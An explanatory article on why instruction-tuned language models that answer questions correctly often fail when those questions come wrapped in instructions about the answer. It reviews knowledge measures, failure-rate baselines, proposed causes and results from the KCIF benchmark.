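# Why instruction-tuned language models can know an answer yet fail to follow an instruction about it

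## What it means for a model to know an answer and to follow an instruction

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and most people use this version. The two abilities mostly go together, but sometimes a model answers a question correctly and then fails when the same question comes with an instruction about what to do with the answer.

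"What is the capital of Australia?" is a direct question when it stands alone, and the correct reply is "Canberra". It becomes a wrapped question when it is placed inside an instruction, called a wrapper. A wrapper can change the form of the answer. If the model is told to print the capital with its letters reversed, the correct output is "arrebnaC". If it is told to translate the question into French, the correct output is "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?", and "Canberra" is wrong. If it is told to give a wrong answer on purpose, "Sydney" is acceptable but "Canberra" is not. Researchers can build wrappers systematically around existing exam questions, as in the benchmark *KCIF* (2024).

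The three wrappers depend on the fact to different degrees. Printing the answer backwards requires both the fact and the ability to reverse a word. Translation requires knowledge of French but not of geography. Giving a deliberately wrong answer depends only partly on the fact, because a model that picks at random among four options will be wrong three times in four.

### From predicting text to following requests

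Most of the computation used to train a model goes into pretraining, which Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens to autocomplete. The network processes a text one word at a time and predicts the next word, and training then adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. Pretraining supplies broad factual knowledge, but it does not by itself produce a model that follows instructions, because a likely continuation of a written instruction is often more instructions.

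*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020), an early test of instruction following, gave GPT-2, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, tasks such as writing the nth word of a sentence. GPT-2 scored 2% on that task, even though the graders ignored introductory phrases and irrelevant text after the answer. When asked to write three sentences about a photo's caption, it instead wrote more instructions in 19% of its outputs and continued the caption in 17%. The lack of instruction tuning probably explains only part of these failures, since GPT-2 was also small by later standards.

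The usual remedy is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, in the hope that it will also follow new instructions. Post-training includes all training after pretraining. Besides instruction tuning, it includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to a score. The score may come from people's preferences between responses or from an automatic check of the final answer.

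Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Bowman reports that just asking models of the time to "think step by step" let them solve whole categories of problems that they otherwise failed. Many newer models reason this way without being asked, and their makers tend to call it thinking. Anyone who claims that a model can or cannot answer a question therefore needs to specify whether it could reason first.

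Bowman argues that instruction following is "grafted onto" the model with imperfect tools, and that a model will often fail at a request and then succeed once somebody rewords it. A failure in one setting is therefore not reliable evidence that the model lacks the skill or the knowledge. One correct answer is also weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorised that particular example.

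### Three senses of "the model knows"

Bowman sets aside the debate over whether words like "know" should be applied to language models. One can do the same by defining "know" in terms of a measurement, but at least three measurements are in use, and they sometimes give different results.

The simplest evidence that a model knows an answer is that it answers correctly when asked, but the result depends heavily on how many times it is asked and in what wording. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that combine several dated events, after first checking that each model knew the separate facts. The looser check required the model to answer each sub-question correctly once. The stricter check also required consistent, correct answers across paraphrases, which ruled out 15 to 44% of the cases that had passed the looser one.

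A model may also know something in the sense that it answers correctly after a little training on that kind of task. The reasoning is that a few examples can teach a format but not facts they don't contain, so if the model then answers new questions correctly, it must have had the facts already. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the share of a model's capability that a given prompt or training method brings out.

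The results of Yu and colleagues illustrate this, though post-training is much more than a little training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the factual probes, while its instruction-tuned version reached 89.9%. It seems likely that the pretrained model already had most of the dates in its weights but did not produce them in the test's structured format. Yu and colleagues treat it as lacking the facts, but post-training would then have had to teach it a great many dates.

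Skills are harder to judge this way. The same researchers gave the instruction-tuned model reinforcement learning on questions that combine facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the stability of the separate facts changed by only 1 to 3 points, so the model already had the facts before this training. These figures don't show whether the training brought out an existing ability to combine facts or built a new one.

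The remaining sense looks past the output altogether: a probe, meaning a small classifier that someone trains on the model's internal activations, can pick out the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this an exact form. For a question *q*, collect plausible answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and score each answer by some method *S*. Knowledge of the question relative to *S* is then

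K(q; S) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) ÷ (all pairs).

Candidate answers can be scored using only the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, or using a probe. One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When answers were scored by Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating them, the correct answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs, and "BMW" scored highest overall. With the probe, the correct answer ranked higher in all eight.

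The probe found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities, across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The three measurements can disagree because they involve different tasks. A direct question requires the model to produce the answer from the question alone. Training on similar questions gives the model practice in the form of reply. A probe receives the candidate answers and only has to rank them, much as a student may recognise a name in a multiple-choice exam that they could not recall unaided.

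Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on how it is asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, rather than where Oasis played its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly.

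Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since "encoded" required only one success in two tasks and "known" required four out of four. But the definitions cannot explain why models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

### The conditional failure rate

To find out whether an instruction gets in the way of an answer that the model can give, one has to look at the same questions twice. The conditional failure rate is the share of wrapped failures among the questions that the model answers correctly when they are direct:

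conditional failure rate = (right when direct, wrong when wrapped) ÷ (right when direct).

Suppose a model faces 100 questions in both forms, with these results:

| | Right when wrapped | Wrong when wrapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when direct | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong when direct | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Total accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, a loss of 25 points. The conditional failure rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It is higher because it doesn't count the five questions that the model gets right only when they are wrapped, and because its denominator is 80 questions rather than 100.

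Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) use a similar measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They told models to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment of a text, or return twice the answer to a sum. Their rate also starts from the questions that the model answers correctly when asked normally, but it counts only the cases in which the model still gives the ordinary answer. If a model should double 12 and returns 25, it has failed to follow the instruction, but the rate doesn't count this failure. The rate is therefore a lower limit on the conditional failure rate for doubling. For the other two tasks, the two rates are equal, because every reply except the ordinary one complies.

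Their data also show why it matters to condition on the direct answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest model ignored the instruction on 61% of the problems it could solve. Across the whole set it gave the undoubled answer only 27% of the time, but that figure understates the failure because the model could solve only 27% of the problems.

A conditional failure rate above zero does not show that the instruction did any harm. A model that answers each question correctly nine times in ten, at random, will fail about a tenth of the questions it once got right when asked them again unchanged. As a control, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, paraphrased maths problems that a model had already solved, making them longer without changing their meaning. Six models kept between 92.6 and 97.9% of their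 successes, so a failure rate of roughly 2 to 7% can appear with no new demand. Lucky first answers also inflate failure rates. Without the paraphrase check, Yu and colleagues would have overstated theirs by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

Scoring errors can also inflate the measured failure rate. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for maths problems in which a model solves every intermediate step alone but fails the whole problem, even when given the answers to those steps. Such problems made up 33 to 48% of their set, depending on the model. The range fell to 24 to 37% when they removed cases that another language model had flagged as grading or format errors, so about a quarter of the apparent failures may not have been real.

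### What two separate skills would predict

Many wrapped questions require a model both to know an answer and to perform an added operation on it. A model that is imperfect at each task will fail more often when it has to do both. If it answers correctly 80% of the time, and performs the operation correctly 60% of the time when given the answer, it should succeed on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of wrapped questions, assuming the errors are independent. Only a success rate below 48% suggests that the two tasks interfere with each other.

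A conditional failure rate is hard to interpret unless we know how well the model performs the added operation by itself. By the same arithmetic, the added operation should fail on 40% of the questions that the model can answer, so the 37.5% in the table would not be a sign of interference. If the model performed the operation correctly 95% of the time on its own, the expected failure rate would be 5%, and the other 32.5 percentage points would need a different explanation.

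The multiplication rule is common in related research. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats it as a property that a good reasoning model should have, so a model with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 on two independent questions should get both right 56% of the time. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They measured the gap as the accuracy on the chained pairs minus the product of the accuracies on the separate problems (S_comp − S₁ × S₂), and it was negative for most models.

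When a model has to follow several instructions at once, a steep drop in its success rate can look like interference between the instructions even if it comes mostly from multiplying the success rates for each one. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding under instructions, most advanced models scored below 50% when they had to satisfy three or more instructions together. A model that follows each of three independent instructions 79% of the time would follow all three only 49% of the time.

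The separate success rates have to come from trials of each skill alone. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions and tried to predict how often a model would satisfy all of them. When they multiplied success rates from trials with one instruction at a time, the prediction missed by 0.21 on average for five instructions and by 0.34 for ten. When they used each instruction's success rate in the presence of the others, it missed by only 0.04 and 0.02. So the failures were close to independent when the instructions were given together, but the chance of each failure had changed. In a companion test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others. That drop is interference, and a baseline that used the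 20% rate would hide it.

The 48% figure assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other. With success rates of 80% and 60% and no interference, the overlap could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on whether the same questions are hard in both respects. Short, famous city names may be easier both to recall and to reverse, which would raise the expected overlap above 48% and hide some real interference. It is safer to test both parts on every item. A researcher can ask for the capital of Australia, separately ask for "Canberra" in reverse, and then count failures on the combined task only among items where the model managed each part alone.

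The product is not the right baseline for every wrapper. A model trained on text that never mentions Canberra can still translate the question, so its translation should be judged against its success at translating similar sentences. If the instruction is to give a wrong answer, a model that doesn't know the right one is more likely to succeed, so multiplying by the direct accuracy would make the baseline too low.

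## Proposed causes and what each predicts

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and gives the same answer when asked to print the capital backwards. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell why the model failed. The model may have a strong habit of giving plain answers, it may have recalled the name but failed to reverse it, or it may have treated the whole prompt as an ordinary question. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for such failures. Several could be true of the same model, so to test them, researchers should look for a pattern of failures that one explanation predicts and another rules out.

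### Habits that outweigh the instruction

During training, a language model learns which texts are common. On one explanation, it gives the plain answer because plain answers usually follow such questions, and the instruction pushes too weakly in the other direction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived the idea from Bayes' rule. A model that predicts text favours the output with the highest probability given the input, and

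P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output) measures how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the task. If a task has only one correct output, such as reversing a given list of words, P(input | output) should be zero for every other candidate, so how common the correct output is should not matter. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities. It leaves some probability on wrong candidates, which gives common text an advantage over rare text. GPT-4 reversed a sequence of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When asked to count 29 letters in one task, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in ordinary text.

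An example in log-odds shows how an instruction can have a real effect and still lose. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so zero means an even chance. Let the model choose between "Canberra" and "arrebnaC". Habit favours the plain answer by 3, and the instruction shifts the odds by 2 towards the reversed one:

log-odds of "Canberra" = 3 − 2 = 1

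probability of "Canberra" = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

Without the instruction, the model would give the plain answer about 95% of the time. The instruction cuts the odds in favour of that answer from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but the model still gives it about 73% of the time when it samples, and every time if it always outputs its likeliest candidate. The same instruction would bring the plain answer's probability down to 27% if the model's habitual preference for it were only 1 in natural log-odds, and would leave it at 95% if that preference were 5.

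Experimental evidence supports adding log-odds in this way, although it comes from examples rather than instructions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona it would not normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one. Their formula adds the evidence from the examples to a starting value for the persona. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in settings not used to fit the formula. The probability of matching the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly around the halfway point, then levelled off. A one-sentence instruction may not add evidence in the same way as a growing list of examples, so the numbers in the Canberra case are only an illustration.

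The habits could come from more than one stage of training. McCoy and colleagues traced them to pretraining and left instruction tuning for later work. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark, attributes them to fine-tuning, where annotators write responses that follow standard patterns. It inverts those patterns to create eight kinds of request, such as code without comments or advice without lists or paragraph breaks. But it tested only post-trained models, so a low score cannot show which stage produced the habit.

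If habit causes these failures, then among equally difficult operations, they should be more common when the correct output is more unusual. The wrong outputs should also look like the habitual answer. A garbled reversal of "Canberra", such as "arebnraC", would not support this explanation.

### The cost of working on a retrieved fact

A garbled reversal fits better with the idea that the model recalls the fact but then has too little capacity left to manipulate it. A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so if recall uses most of it, little remains for reversing or comparing. Once the model has written the fact down, the fact is part of its input, and the next step can start from there.

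*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested this idea on models trained on invented biographies. A model could give everyone's birth month correctly and still fail to say whether the month's number was even, despite 25,000 training examples of that question. It succeeded only if it wrote the month first. Arithmetic did not seem to be the problem, because GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the weakness may be inherent to generative language models and that larger models would not easily overcome it.

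That conclusion is now partly out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on chains of real facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's score fell to 34% with three steps, so the difficulty had shrunk but not disappeared. Part of Gemini's success came from adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, without which it scored 46% on two steps. Because the numbers supply no information, a lack of computation would explain that gain, but a lack of knowledge would not. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini was using hidden reasoning, which would inflate its scores.

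It is also unclear whether the difficulty is limited to facts stored in the model's weights. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), when the prompt stated a birth year directly, every model found it at least 99% of the time. When finding the year required first identifying an intermediate person, only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Chaining two steps was therefore hard even when the models did not have to recall the facts from their weights. Invented facts may also exaggerate the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real.

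This explanation predicts that the model will fail on wrapped questions more often than the product of its separate success rates implies, but only when it has to transform the answer. Translating the question should cause no extra failures. For reversal, most of the extra failures should disappear if the model writes "Canberra" first. If the model wrote the right answer and then reversed it no better than before, the work of retrieving the answer could not be the reason.

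### Choosing the wrong task

A model told to translate a question about Australia's capital into French might reply "La capitale de l'Australie est Canberra." The French and the fact are both correct, but the model has answered the question instead of translating it. The error seems to be in selecting the task rather than in carrying it out.

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* that models produce content one piece at a time, with no separate step for deciding what kind of response to give. They studied science questions with a hidden fault. One question asserts in passing that quenching and tempering are the same process, then asks about enthalpy in metallurgy. Qwen2.5-72B recognised the fault in 95.0% of questions when the prompt asked whether there was one, but mentioned it in only 10.8% when the prompt just asked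 for an answer.

Their remedy also tests the proposed cause. They trained Qwen to begin each response with a marker for either checking the question or answering it, and the 10.8% rose to 67.8%. The training also exposed the model to about 14,000 faulty questions, so the marker may not account for the whole increase. In a second version, trained on GPT-4's outputs, the marker and the response did not match for 27.5% of the faulty questions, so choosing the right task evidently did not guarantee carrying it out. Faulty questions also differ from wrapped ones because they contain no request to look for faults, whereas a wrapper states the task openly.

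The two explanations overlap, because habit could be what makes a model choose the wrong task, but they differ over when the error happens. If the choice of task is the whole problem, a model given the first word of the translation, "Quelle", should translate the rest correctly. If habit acts on every word, it would still affect the words that follow. McCoy and colleagues report a case of the second kind, in which GPT-4 had to swap each article in a scrambled sentence with the word before it. GPT-4 did not switch to another task, but its output drifted towards a more natural sentence that the input did not support.

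If models fail because they choose the wrong task, their failures should be complete, competent responses to a different request, and should be about as common for easy operations as for hard ones. Half-finished or garbled attempts at the right task would be evidence against this explanation.

### Formats and surface cues instead of a rule

Another possible cause is that the model never learned the rule "do what is asked". It could do well in instruction tuning just by learning what a response to each familiar kind of request looks like. For example, it could learn that "translate" leads to text in another language and a question mark leads to an answer. It would then follow an unfamiliar instruction only when the instruction's cues resembled familiar ones.

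The best-known idea in this area is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, taking 750 from online forums and how-to articles and writing most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model that had also undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback.

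These comparisons measure which response people prefer, and people can prefer a response that misses part of an instruction. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether responses met the requirements of the prompt, and 44 out of 50 did. But 43 of those 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. The model met the requirements of 16 out of 20 prompts that did not, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether unfamiliar requests are harder.

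The hypothesis can also lead to opposite predictions about new wrappers. If pretraining already supplies a general ability to carry out instructions and tuning merely activates it, new wrappers should work. If tuning instead selects from a limited stock of response styles, a wrapper outside that stock should fail. Zhou and colleagues lean towards the first view and take their results on unfamiliar prompts as a sign that the model generalises.

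Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, provide evidence for the more pessimistic reading. They took responses from instruction-tuned models and measured, at each point in the text, how differently the original pretrained model would have continued. Models tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights, departed from the pretrained model mainly at the start of each sentence. For Llama 2 7B, the average divergence was 0.48 over the first 5% of a sentence and 0.13 over the rest. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA teaches a model how to begin a response and which stylistic words to use, while the substance comes from pretraining.

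Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, changed the text throughout, often for the worse. One fully tuned Llama 2 7B, asked what causes the northern lights, described where and when to see them. Its tuning data included a question about the best place in Europe to view them, and the response borrowed from the answer to that question. The same pretrained model, tuned with LoRA on the same data, named the solar wind and the Earth's magnetic field. The fully tuned model seems to have responded to the topic of the request rather than to what the user wanted to know. About 72% of the phrases that experts marked as false or unhelpful in fully tuned models' responses also appeared in the tuning data.

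This result may not generalise to all instruction tuning, because Ghosh and colleagues used openly available tuning data. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 2 7B outperformed every model they tuned, which they attribute to reinforcement learning or better data. Their measure also understates the effect of a change at the start of a response. Once an output begins with "Quelle est", even a pretrained model is likely to continue the translation, so changing one or two opening words can be most of what following the instruction requires.

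Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) raised a different objection, to the hypothesis itself. They argued that if the capabilities were already there, performance should level off after a few tuning examples, but on many tasks it keeps improving with more. Chen, Perin and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), objected that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to some degree. They counted as superficial whatever a model can gain from retraining its final output layer alone, and found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks such as school maths problems.

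Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that both sides have been arguing over undefined terms. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on school maths, while no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without help. Slow progress towards the highest scores doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the last few points may require far more information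 than the rest. Chen and colleagues' result doesn't refute it either, because retraining the output layer, which gave neither short programs nor high scores, was a poor way to adapt the model.

Whether following instructions took more information than maths depended on the model. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of checkable demands such as word counts, but only 5 million for the maths problems. The smaller SmolLM3 needed a little over 10 million bits for IFEval, while its maths score levelled off only at about 50 billion. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included training material for both tests, which could explain some of the drop in the information needed. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%, so either it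 added some ability or the researchers had missed a better way to bring out the ability the model already had.

Even on this definition, the hypothesis could hold whether a model has learned a rule or a set of formats. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapt a model to a task and then test it on the same task, where a model that had learned either one would do well. If models rely on formats and cues, they should fail more often as wrappers become less like those in the tuning data, even when the operation is no harder, and rewording an instruction should sometimes turn success into failure. If a model trained on only a few kinds of instruction followed unfamiliar ones equally well, that would be strong evidence that it had learned a rule.

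### Separate skills without a general mechanism

A model might follow many new instructions without having a general internal mechanism for following instructions. Writing a sentence of exactly four words requires counting, while writing a formal one requires a sense of register. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that models coordinate skills like these to suit each request, without a shared process that checks whether the output follows the instruction. This claim is about the model's internal workings, so it could hold whether tuning had taught few formats or many.

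The opposing view is that a model's activations contain an "instruction-following dimension", a direction that separates successful from failed attempts across tasks. Heo and colleagues (2025) reported such a dimension, and Stolfo and colleagues (2025) improved compliance by altering activations. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on nine tasks in three models and found that one probe for all the tasks generally did worse than separate probes for each. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best general probe. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute this to better organisation of the separate skills, though it could also hint that a shared signal develops with size.

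If instruction following consists only of separate skills, a model's success at printing answers backwards should predict little about its success at giving wrong answers on purpose, and training on one should not improve the other unless they share a skill. These comparisons need to be made within one model or control for overall model quality, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. The explanation would be less plausible if a signal learned from some instructions predicted compliance with unrelated instructions as accurately as a signal learned from the unrelated instructions themselves.

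### The predictions side by side

| Proposed cause | Prediction | What would count against it | Section with the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit outweighs the instruction | More failures as the correct output becomes more unusual; wrong outputs resemble the habitual answer | Equal failure rates for usual and unusual outputs of equal difficulty | Instructions to give a wrong or unusual answer |
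| Working on a retrieved fact costs more than retrieving it | Extra failures only where the model must transform the answer; writing the answer first removes most of them | Extra failures that remain after the model has written the right answer | Models trained on invented facts |
| The model chooses the wrong task | Competent responses to a different request; the first words of the right response rescue the rest | Mostly garbled or unfinished attempts at the right task | Questions embedded in a larger task |
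| Tuning teaches formats and surface cues | More failures as wrappers become less like the tuning data, at equal difficulty | Equal success with familiar and unfamiliar wrappers | Transfer of instruction following to new tasks, wordings and constraints |
| There are only separate skills | Little connection between success on unrelated instructions within one model | One internal signal that predicts or controls compliance across unrelated instructions | Signals inside the model that predict success or failure |

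## The same question with and without an instruction about its answer

To compare these explanations, researchers need to ask a model the same questions with and without an instruction about the answer. The benchmark *KCIF* (Knowledge-Conditioned Instruction Following) contains thousands of such questions. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built it in *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks* by adding simple instructions to multiple-choice questions, such as to print the answer backwards. All 19 models they tested did much worse with the instructions than without them. But a model's performance could drop that much just because it is bad at writing text backwards, so the size of the drop doesn't show why it happens.

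### How KCIF wraps a question

The questions come from five existing tests. BoolQ gives a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, PIQA offers two ways to do an everyday physical task, and Winogrande offers two words to fill a gap in a sentence. MathQA has maths word problems with five options, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options. The full benchmark has nearly 7,900 questions. The results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-405B come from a "Lite" version with 950. "Knowledge" is a loose word for what these questions require, since the answer to a BoolQ question is in the passage and a MathQA answer has to be calculated.

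Every question comes with two plain instructions, one to print the label of the correct option and one to print its text. Printing the label is the nearest thing in KCIF to a direct question, and the score on it serves as the baseline. There are 13 kinds of instruction in all. One MathQA problem concerns a man who walks at 5 km per hour and crosses a bridge in 15 minutes. The options for the bridge's length in metres are (a) 600, (b) 750, (c) 1000, (d) 1250 and (e) none of these. The outputs below follow from KCIF's definitions:

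| Instruction | Correct output | Does the model need the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Print the label of the correct option | d | Yes |
| Print its text | 1250 | Yes |
| Print it with two decimal places | 1250.00 | Yes |
| Add one to it | 1251 | Yes |
| Print it in reverse | 0521 | Yes |
| Print it with "ENDOFRESPONSE" attached | 1250ENDOFRESPONSE | Yes |
| List the wrong options from smallest to largest | 600, 750, 1000, none of these | Yes, to leave it out |
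| Sort all the options and join their last characters | 0000e | No |

When the answer is a word, the instruction may be to print it in capitals or in alternating case, so that "desks" becomes "DeSkS".

Every prompt told the model to think step by step and then give its final output after the word "Response:". This requirement had little effect on the models' scores, because over 94% of outputs contained that word and Murthy and colleagues tried to find the final output in the rest. A program then removed surrounding spaces and quotation marks and checked for an exact match, so a model got no credit if it dropped a full stop or corrected a spelling mistake in an option while copying it.

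People found the instructions clear. Two computer scientists who worked through 75 examples got 74 and 71 of them right. However, in at least one published example, the instruction conflicts with the expected output. The instruction is to sort the options 124%, 120%, 96%, 90% and 64% in alphabetical order and join their last digits. The expected output, 40604, comes from sorting by size, while alphabetical order, in which "120" comes before "64", gives 04406. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have been marked wrong. If the same mismatch affects other numerical options, some of the measured losses on sorting tasks are scoring errors.

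KCIF also sorts many wrong outputs automatically by comparing them with lists of likely mistakes. Suppose the instruction is to print the length of the bridge in reverse. Printing "1250" or "d" is an instruction error, because the model chose the right option but did not reverse it. Printing "0001" is a knowledge error, because the model correctly reversed the wrong option, 1000. Printing "1000" counts as both.

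This method classified about 80% of errors, but it would leave most mistakes in carrying out an instruction unclassified, because no list of likely mistakes can cover them all. For example, a model that tries to reverse 1250 and prints "0251" has chosen the right answer and understood the instruction, but has misplaced two digits. Murthy and colleagues suggest that unclassified outputs are probably the more severe failures to follow instructions. Some are, such as outputs that never reach a final answer, but misplacing two digits is a mild failure in a separate skill, reversing a number.

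### How much the models lost

GPT-4o printed the correct label for 81% of the questions. With the added instructions, its score was 29 percentage points lower on average across five groups of instructions. The smallest Qwen model lost about nine tenths of its score.

| Model | Score when printing the label | Loss when printing the text instead | Average loss under the added instructions | Share of the label score lost |
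|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 90.5% |

Two models with similar label scores can differ considerably when they also have to follow an instruction about the answer. Qwen2.5-14B scores only 6 points below the 72-billion-parameter version at choosing labels, but it loses over half its score under the added instructions, while the larger model loses a little over a third. Murthy and colleagues found the same advantage for larger models in every family they tested.

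The smallest Qwen model's score of 0.36 is barely evidence that it knew anything, because three of the five tests have only two options and random guessing across all five would get about a third of the labels right. Guessing does not explain why the score fell with the instructions, since a model that guessed but followed the instructions perfectly would keep its score. But it would be wrong to say that this model knew the answers and failed to use them.

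The figures for Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest models, are inconsistent. Its losses in the five groups of instructions average 0.41, but the printed average is 0.34. The error is probably in the group figures, because subtracting 0.34 from the model's label score of 0.83 gives 0.49, which matches its score of 0.4888 in a separate ranking of the models. IBM, where Murthy and colleagues work, also gives 0.4888 in its public list of results. That list still contains only models from 2024, which are several generations old.

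Each of these losses is a difference between two averages, so it only puts limits on the conditional failure rate. Suppose GPT-4o gets 81 of 100 questions right when it prints the label and 52 right when it follows an added instruction. At least 29 of the 81 must have gone wrong, so the rate is at least 36%. It could be as high as 59% if all 19 questions it first missed came out right with the instruction, because then only 33 of the 81 stayed right.

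Even these limits assume that both scores come from the same questions, which is only partly true. The baseline appears to cover all five tests, but the instructions to change a number apply only to MathQA and MMLU-Pro, which are probably harder than the two-option tests. Some of the apparent loss under those instructions may therefore be due to harder questions. Anyone who has the outputs for each question could calculate the conditional rate exactly.

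### Whether the added operation explains the loss

Under the multiplication baseline, GPT-4o's result can be explained without any interference between knowing the answer and following the instruction. If it has the right answer 81% of the time and gets 52% of the wrapped questions right, a 64% success rate at the operation would account for the result. This explanation depends on whether GPT-4o really is that poor at operations such as reversing, sorting and reformatting when it is given the text.

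KCIF partially tests this with an instruction to sort all the options and join their last characters. The result doesn't depend on the right answer, and the options are in the prompt, so a model can follow the instruction without understanding the question. GPT-4o did so 63% of the time, just under the 64% that the baseline requires.

One can take this a step further with Murthy and colleagues' figures. Another group of instructions concerns only the wrong options, so a model has to find the right answer, leave it out and work on the rest. Multiplying the label score by the score on the task with all the options gives a rough prediction for this group:

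| Model | Printing the label | Sorting all options | Product of the two | Actual score on wrong-option instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

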